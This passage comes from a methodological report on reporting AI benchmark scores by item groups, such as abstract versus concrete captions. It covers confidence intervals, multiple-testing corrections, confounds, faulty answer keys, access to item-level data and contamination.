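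Resampling whole sources instead of single items, a common way to estimate the uncertainty, works badly with few sources. Qiu also drew 40 programming tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, intervals from resampling contained the true score only 53% of the time. With a single repository they never did, because there were no other sources to resample. Widening the usual intervals with a ρ estimated from ten other systems' results raised the figure to 94% or 95%. Evaluators should therefore report the number of sources as well as the number of items, and they can use older results to help them plan.

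### Intervals for small groups

The usual interval also fails when a group is small or a score is close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many evaluations and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

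Suppose a model gets 18 of 20 abstract items right. The usual interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%, while the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. If the model gets all 20 right, the usual interval has zero width, implying certainty that the model never fails. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Groups this small are common. Bowyer and colleagues note that some of FrontierMath's 23 categories have fewer than three problems. No formula makes a score on three problems informative, but a suitable interval at least shows how uncertain the score is.

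### Many splits, many false alarms

If there is no real gap between two groups of items, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding one. For m independent tests, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives this chance as over 64% for 20 tests. An evaluator who splits a benchmark by 20 irrelevant properties will therefore probably find at least one apparent weakness that is due to chance.

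*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends two corrections. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests has to reach 0.25%. This is simple, but detecting a 5-point gap would then take about 2,990 items per group instead of 1,570. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps rather than the chance of any false alarm. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05 / m, and reports that gap and all those before it.

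Suppose five splits have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only the first is significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four are significant. Jiang and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when they tested how pictures change models' ratings.

Both corrections can be too cautious when the tests overlap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that comparisons between models on shared items are correlated, and that resampling methods can exploit this. One such method randomly swaps the models' results on each item and records the largest difference across all comparisons, repeating this thousands of times. An observed difference counts as significant only if it exceeds the largest difference from the shuffled data in 95% of the shuffles.

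Corrections work only if evaluators count every split they tried. For example, the previous section described 36 ways to split a captioning benchmark by concreteness. With 36 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. These splits use mostly the same items, so the chance is lower, but it could still be far above 5%. The best protection is to name the property, the cut-off and the measure of performance before seeing any results, as Burnell and colleagues also advise where possible. A single split named in advance needs no correction.

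Evaluators who want to explore can split the items into two parts. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, searches one part of the data and tests what it finds on the other. The drawback is that each part has fewer items.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Evaluators with many small groups can make each estimate more precise by using the results of the others. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, adapt a method that survey statisticians use for small regions. In its simplest form,

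estimate = γ × (the group's own score) + (1 − γ) × (the score predicted from all groups), with γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

Here σ² is the variance of the groups' true accuracy around the prediction, and d is the squared standard error of the group's own score. Suppose the prediction is 70%, σ is 8 points and a group scores 50%. With 25 items, the standard error is 10 points, γ is 64/164 = 0.39, and the estimate is 62%. With 400 items, γ is 0.91 and the estimate is 52%.

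Kawano and colleagues tested the approach on a benchmark and on conversations with AI systems, where they already knew every outcome. It was more accurate than using each group's score alone, and its intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. Two earlier methods are similar. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) produces estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and *SureMap* (2024) can use other clients' evaluations of the same model.

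The drawback is that a small group with a real weakness looks closer to average than it is. In the example, a true accuracy of 50% would appear as 62%, so evaluators should publish the raw score too. The method also needs enough groups to estimate σ, so it is of little use for a simple split into concrete and abstract items, but it could help with 20 topics that each have a concrete and an abstract part.

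### Where to cut the scale

Studies of concreteness have split the scale at its midpoint, compared the top and bottom quarters, or used bins of equal width. This choice can change the result. If a model does worst on captions in the middle of the scale, perhaps because their words are ambiguous, comparing only the top and bottom quarters would miss that weakness.

| Concreteness | Captions | Accuracy |
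|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50 | 90% |
| 2 to 3 | 150 | 60% |
| 3 to 4 | 300 | 50% |
| 4 to 5 | 500 | 78% |

If accuracy is constant within each row, the same answers lead to four different conclusions:

| Comparison | Abstract group | Concrete group | Concrete minus abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below and above the midpoint of 3 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0 |
| Lower and upper half of the captions | 57% | 78% | +21 |
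| Lowest and highest quarter of the captions | 64% | 78% | +14 |
| Lowest and highest of the four equal bins | 90% | 78% | −12 |

Splitting at the midpoint uses the same boundary for every benchmark, but it can produce very unequal groups. Halves and quarters have equal numbers of items, but their boundaries depend on the benchmark. For example, the most abstract quarter of a set of photo captions may consist of words that would count as fairly concrete elsewhere. Equal-width bins show the shape best, though the bins at the ends may hold few items.

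Splitting items into groups also discards information. If concreteness is normally distributed and accuracy changes linearly with it, comparing the two halves retains only about 64% of the information about the slope. Comparing the extreme quarters retains about 81%, even though it leaves out half the items, because items near the middle add little. The accuracy gap is larger between extreme quarters than between halves, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

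A regression on the continuous rating needs no cut-off and uses every item, but it can also mislead. A straight line fitted to the midpoint of each of the four rows above rises by about 5 points per rating point and misses the dip. Evaluators should plot the results in bins before fitting a regression, and allow for a curve if they see one.

### When the groups differ in other ways

A score gap between abstract and concrete items may be caused by a *confound*, another property that varies along with concreteness, rather than by abstractness itself. Abstract words are more often verbs, and in all four of Hessel and colleagues' datasets they also tended to be more common. Captions with abstract words may be longer. When evaluators pool several datasets, the abstract items may come mostly from one of them.

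Suppose a system matches 90% of short captions and 60% of long ones, whether they are concrete or abstract. If 70% of abstract captions and 30% of concrete ones are long, the system will score 69% on abstract captions and 81% on concrete ones, a 12-point gap due entirely to length.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently on groups of people whose data differ, so a gap alone doesn't prove that the model is at fault. Likewise, even an ideal system would find the photograph for the caption "A nice location" less often than the one for "A red double-decker bus", because the first caption fits so many photographs.

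One remedy they study is to weight the items so that the groups match on the confounding property. If short and long captions each carry half the weight in both groups, the system in the example scores 75% on both and the gap disappears. This requires enough short and long captions in each group. If every abstract caption is long, no weighting can separate the two properties.

### A regression for two models

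With several confounds, a regression is more practical than weighting. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% accuracy, positive above it and negative below. For two models that answer the same items, an evaluator could fit

log-odds = b₀ + b₁M + b₂C + b₃(M × C) + b₄L + b₅F + b₆V + d + u.

M is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. C is the item's concreteness rating minus 3. L is the item's length and F is the logarithm of its words' frequency, each with its average subtracted. V is 1 if the main word is a verb and 0 if it is a noun.

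| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b₀ | Model A's log-odds on a typical noun item with a rating of 3, in the first dataset |
| b₁ | Model B's lead over Model A at a rating of 3 |
| b₂ | change in A's log-odds for each extra point of concreteness, with the other properties unchanged |
| b₃ | how much B's change per point differs from A's, so B's own change is b₂ + b₃ |
| b₄ and b₅ | change for each extra word of length, and for each unit of log frequency |
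| b₆ | difference between verb items and noun items |
| d | difference between each dataset and the first one |
| u | how easy the item is for reasons the other terms don't cover |

The coefficient b₃ is the most important for judging whether abstract items are a particular weakness of one model. Suppose b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0.2, b₂ = 0.5 and b₃ = −0.3. On typical items, A's accuracy then rises from 27% at a rating of 1 to 73% at a rating of 5, while B's rises only from 45% to 65%.

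In this form, the regression assumes that length affects both models equally. If B handles long captions better and abstract captions are longer, b₃ will partly measure B's skill with long captions. The evaluator should then add an M × L term. Datasets can also affect the two models differently. In Roy and colleagues' study, the smaller vision model's gain was much larger on PIQA than on the other datasets, so the regression would need a separate model difference for each dataset, not just a d that is the same for both models.

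The term u makes this a *mixed model*. In February 2026, NIST recommended that evaluators consider such models, which it had fitted to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The intervals were often narrower than with simple averages, but the method required more assumptions. The results also suggest that question difficulty may be confounded with subject. In the science test GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty estimates from the mixed models, and chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models. Splitting this test into questions that language models find easy and hard would therefore also partly separate chemistry from physics and biology.

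Controlling for a confound that is closely correlated with concreteness makes the estimated effect of concreteness less precise. Hessel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between concreteness and rarity in the British Library books. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation this high roughly doubles the variance of that estimate, since 1 / (1 − 0.71²) is about 2. The evaluator would need about twice as many items for the same precision.

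### When not to control

Concreteness affects performance partly through other properties, and controlling for those properties removes the effect an evaluator wants to measure. For example, abstract words may be hard because their images vary widely. If a regression on human ratings also includes a measure of how similar the images are, the coefficient for concreteness may fall to zero. Image similarity would then account for the difference in difficulty, but abstract captions would still be harder than concrete ones.

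Difficulty estimated from model results is an especially bad control, because it may already include the effect of abstractness. In Qiu's programming tasks, for example, adjusting for how often other systems solved each task reduced the typical correlation between results from the same repository from 0.034 to 0.012. Difficulty therefore accounts for much of the difference between repositories, but the tasks in some repositories are still harder.

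Which gap to report depends on the question. A photo agency needs the unadjusted gap, because its searches fail just as often whether meaning or length makes its abstract captions hard. A researcher who wants to know whether abstractness itself makes captions harder needs the gap adjusted for length. Pfohl and colleagues advise evaluators to state their causal assumptions, because evaluators can't tell from the results alone which properties to control for.

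Neither version corrects for how items were selected for the benchmark. If its builders kept only captions that most people could match to a photograph, they probably removed the hardest abstract ones, and the size of the gap before that selection can't be estimated from the remaining items. Kawano and colleagues demonstrate a related problem with PRISM, a set of conversations that users rated for satisfaction. They sampled the responses users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, then analyzed the sample as if it were random. Larger samples narrowed the intervals, but the estimates were off by about as much as in small samples.

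### Noise in the property

Errors in the concreteness ratings usually make the effect of concreteness look smaller. With a single property and purely random errors, the estimated slope is roughly

true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true ratings and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If 25 people rate each word and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, E is 1.44/25, or about 0.06, and the estimate keeps 95% of the true slope. The lowest typical error for a model in Jiang and colleagues' experiment was 0.745. If all of that were random, the estimate would keep only 64%, so a slope of 0.5 would appear as 0.32. More raters don't help if the rating is for the wrong sense of a word.

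Sorting errors have a similar effect on groups:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − the share of wrong items in one group − the share in the other).

When Kiela and colleagues sorted words by image dispersion, about 19% of the words in each group were misclassified. If these errors are unrelated to a model's success, a true gap of 20 points between the groups would appear as 12.4 points.

Noise in the measurement of a confound can inflate the estimated effect of concreteness rather than shrink it. If an evaluator measures frequency badly, controlling for it removes only part of its influence, and the regression may attribute the rest to concreteness.

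### Ceilings, floors and guessing

Gaps in percentage points are hard to compare between strong and weak models. Suppose one model scores 95% on concrete items and 90% on abstract ones, and another scores 55% and 45%. The first gap is smaller in points (5 against 10) but larger in log-odds (0.75 against 0.40). The first model's error rate is twice as high on abstract items as on concrete ones, while the second's is only 22% higher.

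So which model has the larger drop on abstract items can depend on whether the drop is measured in points or log-odds, and b₃ in the regression may have the opposite sign from the difference in points. Points are better for estimating how many extra failures users will see. Log-odds are usually better for comparing models with different overall scores, but near 0% and 100% a single item can change them a lot. Publishing both group scores lets readers calculate either measure.

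A benchmark is too easy to reveal a gap between two groups of items if a model scores nearly 100% on both, and too hard if it scores nearly zero on both. For this reason, *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), advises evaluators to check a benchmark's range of difficulty. It also suggests power analysis to judge whether there are enough items. Evaluators who report separate scores should make both checks for each group.

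Guessing narrows the score gap between groups of items on multiple-choice tests. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is g + (1 − g)k, where g is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, a model that can answer 60% of concrete questions and 40% of abstract ones will score 70% and 55%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. With two options it shrinks to 10. Subtracting g from each score and dividing by 1 − g restores the gap, but it increases the standard error by the same factor, so it adds no precision. The correction matters most when one group has more two-option questions than the other. It is only approximate, since models can often rule out some options.

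### What to report

Miller suggests reporting each score with its standard error, the number of questions and the number of independent sources, and adding the paired difference between models. The table below extends this layout to separate scores for each group, using the invented Models A and B from the opening section. It assumes that every caption has its own photograph and that the two models' results correlate at 0.3 within each group. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method for single scores.

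A note under such a table should name the source of the ratings, the rule for scoring a caption, the cut-off and when the evaluator chose it. It should also give the number of splits the evaluator tried, the score from guessing, and any adjusted estimate with its controls. Barocas and colleagues argue that documenting choices like these helps others interpret the results. The overall difference between A and B is well within the margin of error, but the difference in each group is clear.

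| | Captions | Photographs | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80.0% (77.4 to 82.4) | 79.6% (77.0 to 82.0) | −0.4 (−3.3 to +2.5) |
| Concrete | 800 | 800 | 90.0% (87.7 to 91.9) | 82.0% (79.2 to 84.5) | −8.0 (−10.8 to −5.2) |
| Abstract | 200 | 200 | 40.0% (33.5 to 46.9) | 70.0% (63.3 to 75.9) | +30.0 (+22.2 to +37.8) |
| Abstract minus concrete | | | −50.0 (−57.1 to −42.9) | −12.0 (−18.9 to −5.1) | +38.0 (+29.7 to +46.3) |

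## Labelling cost, faulty answer keys and missing item results

Before reporting scores by concreteness or difficulty, an evaluator has to label every item. Burnell and colleagues warn that this can take a lot of work, but simple judgments are fairly cheap. At the rate Brysbaert and colleagues paid, 25 ratings of a word cost roughly 6 cents. For a benchmark of abstract ideas in pictures, *What Makes a Maze Look Like a Maze?* (2024) reports that five people labelled each pair of question and image, at $12 an hour. At that rate, if a judgment takes 30 seconds, five labels for each of 1,000 items would take about 42 hours and cost $500, plus the researchers' own time.

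Languages other than English are harder to cover. The French collection mentioned earlier has less than a twentieth as many words as the English one. An evaluator could translate unrated words and use the English ratings, but a translation may have different senses from the original. Publishing the share of words with ratings would help, since the score for a text with many unrated words is based only on the few rated ones.

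The average word rating of a long document is not very informative. Suppose a question about a 2,000-word report depends on ten words. Lowering the rating of all ten from 5 to 2 would lower the report's average by only 0.015. It makes more sense to rate only the question and the relevant passage.

Word concreteness is even less useful for agent tasks. "Fix the login page" is a fairly concrete instruction, but its difficulty depends on the code behind the page. Human completion time is a better measure, though it doesn't account for the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. In data from *Every Eval Ever*, switching from one scaffold to another on the agent benchmark CORE-Bench Hard raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

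### What automatic labelling costs

Software can label items very quickly, so most of the effort goes into checking the labels. The small model that Yanuka and colleagues trained to score captions would take about 22 seconds to score 1,000.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, had four language models sort 2,155 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks into those that test knowledge and those that require analysis. The models' agreement was fairly high, at 0.753 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but models can also agree on a wrong label. The labels still showed that four of the benchmarks consisted almost entirely of knowledge questions (over 95%). One of these has only 100 questions, so at most four would be analytical, which is too few for a separate score.

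*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tests an auditing method on 30,908 ImageNet images, 8.09% of which have a wrong label. Estimating this rate to within two percentage points took about 1,400 to 1,500 checks, or around 12 hours of work at 30 seconds each. The same approach would work for automatic concreteness labels, but an evaluator who wants this precision for both abstract and concrete items needs about that many checks in each group. With only 200 abstract items, it is simpler to check them all.

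### Hard items with wrong answers

The next obstacle is errors in the *answer key*, the list of answers that count as correct. If a share e of these answers is wrong and a model never gives the same wrong answers, its score can't exceed 1 − e. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong for concrete items and 30% for abstract items, a perfect model would score 95% and 70%, a 25-point gap caused entirely by the faulty key.

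Selecting items that models fail makes this problem much worse. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran many image classifiers on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which people have relabelled twice.

| Images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 misclassifies (about a quarter) | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers in the main group misclassify (1,892) | 61% |

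The arithmetic behind this is

share of wrong labels among the selected images = π × c / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of mislabelled images that the selection keeps, and f is the share of all images that it keeps. With π = 11.1%, f = 3.8% and a result of 61%, c is about 21%. The selection therefore keeps about a fifth of the mislabelled images but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

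Of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, only 11% were correctly labelled and showed a single object, which is what a builder of a hard test would want. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier might have named a different one.

Human checks can prevent many of these labelling errors. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but one annotator found only 10% of its labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. People had picked out the clear photographs of single objects from these images. The classifier also had only 200 categories to choose from, and Guo found that a selection collects fewer label errors when there are fewer categories.

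Difficulty levels that experts assign don't necessarily have this problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI revised FrontierMath. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 43% of the 300 easier problems and 38% of the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the overall figure as 42%. The rate of known errors was thus no higher in the hardest tier than in the others, although Epoch AI removed 14% of its problems and under 2% of the rest. Perhaps faults in very hard problems are more difficult to repair, or to find. The GPT-5.2 scores by tier given earlier date from before the revision.

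### Humanity's Last Exam and physics

Humanity's Last Exam, whose organizers generally rejected questions that leading models could answer, has needed even more repair. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 items, with models as an additional check. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Revisions could be to the question, the answer or the worked solution, so some of the 1,143 revised items may have had correct answer keys.

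Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other items hardly changed, roughly a quarter of the items probably had such an error. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but they used outside experts and published their revisions, so others can check them.

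In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks, including the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows scores on those questions before and after the review.

| Model | Before (202 questions) | After (116 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 64.9% |

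The original scores clearly understated what the models could do, but the new ones may be somewhat too high. The physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by Sol had failed. If Sol scored zero on all 86 dropped questions, removing them would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to 82.3%. It is right to drop faulty questions, but those that Sol happened to get "right" stayed in, as did those that only hurt other models. This one-sided selection may partly explain why Sol's lead over Gemini grew from 6 points to 14.

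The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the physicists dropped only one question. They repaired 29 others, and Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method.

Grading is sometimes wrong even when the answer key is right. In PHYBench, the program that compares answers gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. Across the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists attributed only 4 of the 152 supposed errors they reviewed to the model.

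Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Yet OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently found some tests were still too narrow or too wide.

### When people grade the answers

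Human graders make mistakes too, and probably more of them on abstract items. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ),

where r is the score that graders report, θ is the model's true accuracy, s is the share of correct answers they accept, and α is the share of wrong answers they accept.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on both concrete and abstract items. On concrete items, graders accept 98% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, so the reported score is 78.8%. On abstract items, they accept 85% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so the reported score is 70.0%, and the gap of almost 9 points comes entirely from grading errors.

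If experts regrade a sample from each group, the evaluator can estimate s and α and recover the true accuracy as (r − α) / (s − α). For the abstract items, this gives (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 80%. Each group needs its own values of s and α, because using a single average for both groups would leave some of the false gap.

### Telling a hard item from a faulty one

An item can have a low success rate because it is hard or because its answer key is wrong. Comparing results across models can often show which, because stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to give the official answer to a hard item, but often less likely to give it when the key is wrong.

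Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this into a test. They add two parameters to the item response formula from earlier:

P(official answer) = c + (d − c) × logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)).

The parameter c is the probability that a very weak model's answer matches the key, and d is the same probability for an arbitrarily strong model. Each item is fitted twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often, so the key may be wrong.

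The test flagged 874 of 20,986 items, based on the answers of 114 models. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 reached these verdicts by combining the judgments of several other models, so the figures partly measure agreement between models.

Simpler signals of a faulty answer key are less reliable. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions because most models disagreed with the key. An automatic checker with web search examined 998 of them, confirmed 238 errors (23.8%) and classified 653 as false alarms. When most models disagree with a key, it is therefore worth checking, but their disagreement alone does not justify changing it.

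People still need to do some of the checking. On ImageNet-A, a human annotator found 10% of the labels wrong, while the two models Guo used as judges marked only 4% as wrong and missed most of the errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an earlier review of the knowledge test MMLU, found that faulty questions were hard to repair automatically even when people had already identified the type of error.

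An evaluator comparing abstract and concrete items should have people check a random sample of both, including items that models got right. Checking only the failures would usually raise the lower-scoring group's score more, because that group has more failures that could be attributed to faulty answer keys.

Correcting an answer key doesn't always change results much. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo rescored these images with corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, and the top ten models moved at most two places in the ranking.

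### Does "beauty" have one correct picture?

Many abstract words have no single right answer to put in the key. People can usually tell whether a picture suits an abstract word. In a test by Ding and colleagues, people rated the relevance of icons at an average of 3.86 out of 5 for their own abstract label and 1.85 for a random one. But several pictures can suit the same word, as a sunset and a face both suit beauty.

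People may not agree on why two pictures of the same idea differ. Tater and colleagues showed 13 people pairs of images for 18 concepts and asked them to choose among the five reasons described earlier, such as different senses or backgrounds. Overall agreement was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the researchers describe agreement on most images as high.

When a retrieval test accepts only one photograph per caption, this ambiguity lowers the score for abstract captions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs fit "a beautiful place" equally well, and two fit "a red double-decker bus". Even a perfect system has to guess among them, so it picks the photograph in the answer key 5% of the time for the first caption and 50% for the second.

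If the key included every suitable photograph, the system would score 100% on both. But building such a key takes many more human judgments. Such a key also makes guessing easier, since a random choice would be right 2% of the time for the first caption instead of 0.1%. The chance level should therefore appear beside each score.

Another option is to replace the key with a list of criteria. *ACVA-Bench* does this for image generators. A language model starts from dictionary definitions, breaks each concept into parts, identifies objects, relations and layouts that could express them, and drafts weighted questions about the picture. People then review the questions and adjust the weights. Two quite different pictures can both score well, but the scores depend on whether the criteria cover the ways people might picture the concept. The definitions come from two Chinese dictionaries, so criteria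 based on another language might differ.

The benchmark in *What Makes a Maze Look Like a Maze?* avoids the ambiguity by stating the interpretation in the question. In one example, people imagine that an image represents the solar system and say whether something in it represents the sun. This makes the answer clearer, but the question no longer tests whether a model would come up with the interpretation on its own.

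An evaluator can also keep the original key and mark the items on which people disagree. In VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, Guo marked an official answer as disputed if fewer than half of the question's ten annotators had given it. Reporting the score on abstract items with and without the disputed ones would show how much they affect it.

### Who can see the item results

Even with labels and a sound answer key, an evaluator still needs the score on each item. The 2018 analysis that Burnell and colleagues cite is old, but item results are still often missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used average scores in 2025 because item results weren't available for many benchmarks, and even the averages covered only 19% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

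The OpenEval archive from *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* is large but incomplete. Each dataset has results for between 11 and 252 of the archive's 444 models, and the responses cover at most about 15% of all model-item pairs. The archive may therefore include the benchmark a researcher needs but lack results for the models they want to study.

*Every Eval Ever* had collected results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. Item results are optional, and the format only partly supports multimodal tests, a particular drawback for research on concreteness. Important settings are often missing too. In 98% of entries, the service or software that ran the model is unknown.

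These settings can change a score a lot. The language model LLaMA 65B has been reported to score both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because different software ran the test. Item results can help explain such differences. The team reran some older tests and found that one set of official scores was zero because the recorded answers were empty. The average alone would have made the model look weak.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Their format traces each score through several levels, including one for parts of a benchmark. Separate scores for concrete and abstract items would fit at that existing level.

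Outsiders sometimes can't see a benchmark's questions or solutions. SecBench has 47,910 cybersecurity questions, but Berriche and colleagues found that its makers had released only 3,000. The official solutions to CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, are unavailable, so Ansari and colleagues had to derive their own for 56 of its 70 problems. Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 with the original wording, while the published score on all 70 was 32.3%. They attribute most of the difference to the evaluation method, but they couldn't trace it without the per-problem results behind the published score.

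### Openness and contamination

The main argument for secrecy is *contamination*. Published items can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember the answers. If a model knows the answers to a share q of the items and would otherwise get a share p right, its score is

q + (1 − q)p.

A model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 70% if it has memorized a quarter of the answers. This contamination can also distort a comparison between groups. If the concrete captions came from a popular website and the abstract ones were new, only the model's score on the concrete captions would rise.

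In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to be open by default about an evaluation's purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, but to withhold part of the test set. Comparing scores on the public and withheld parts then shows whether contamination is likely. The institute also notes that developers can use released items to generate similar training data, so the risk would fall substantially only if evaluators withheld a large share of the items.

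According to the formula in the previous section, this check needs about 350 items in each part to reliably detect the difference between 70% and 60%. A benchmark with 200 abstract items is too small to show whether contamination has raised its abstract score by 10 percentage points.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* is more in favour of making items public. It argues that developers can then filter known items out of their training data more easily, and that outsiders can check the developers' claims. This depends on developers wanting to filter the items out. The paper also accepts compromises such as secret test sets, access for verified researchers, and release after a fixed delay.

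Another good compromise for separate scores is to publish a table without the text of the items. Each row would give an item's number, concreteness rating, length and source, and every model's score on it. Anyone could then calculate the gap, move the cut-off or fit the regression described in the previous section. The AAIMES advice suggests something similar for dangerous material, such as questions about weapons, where evaluators can share descriptive data and perhaps invented examples.

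With only such a table and not the text, outside researchers can't label new features, rate the captions differently or find wrong answer keys. The benchmark's owner could partly solve this by running other researchers' labelling software on the secret text and adding the results to the table as a new column. The table should leave out models' answers, because they may repeat the question and so reveal the secret text.

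### What developers gain from one number

When a leaderboard ranks models by their average score, improvements on the larger group of items count for more. In the invented benchmark of 800 concrete and 200 abstract items, one extra point on the concrete items raises the average by 0.8, and one on the abstract items by 0.2. If both take the same effort, a developer who wants a higher rank should work on the concrete items. Showing both group scores wouldn't change the ranking, but it would let readers see when the abstract items had been neglected.

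Developers also choose what to publish. Reuel and colleagues compared cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported a result. The outside reports included 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' reports included none. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A developer who leaves out the settings is unlikely to publish an unflattering score on abstract items.

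Benchmark makers could make it more obvious when a report omits group scores by having their scoring software print them along with the average. Burnell and colleagues suggest that funders could require researchers to publish item results, and that giving each set of results a permanent identifier would let its creators get credit when others use it.

Once a split is public, developers can optimize for it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the share of tasks the best models solved on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of this is surely real progress, but we can't tell how much from the public tasks alone.

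A model's agreement with wrong keys can be a warning sign. Land and Bikel tested *reward models*, which score other models' answers during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but its answers alone can't show which. An evaluator who finds wrong keys among the abstract items could keep a few of them as a similar check, without scoring them or announcing that they are there.

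The best protection is to keep the labelling rule public and replace the items regularly. Replacing items is easier with human concreteness ratings than with model-derived difficulty, because new captions can be labelled from the existing list of ratings, while estimating their difficulty requires running a panel of models on them first.
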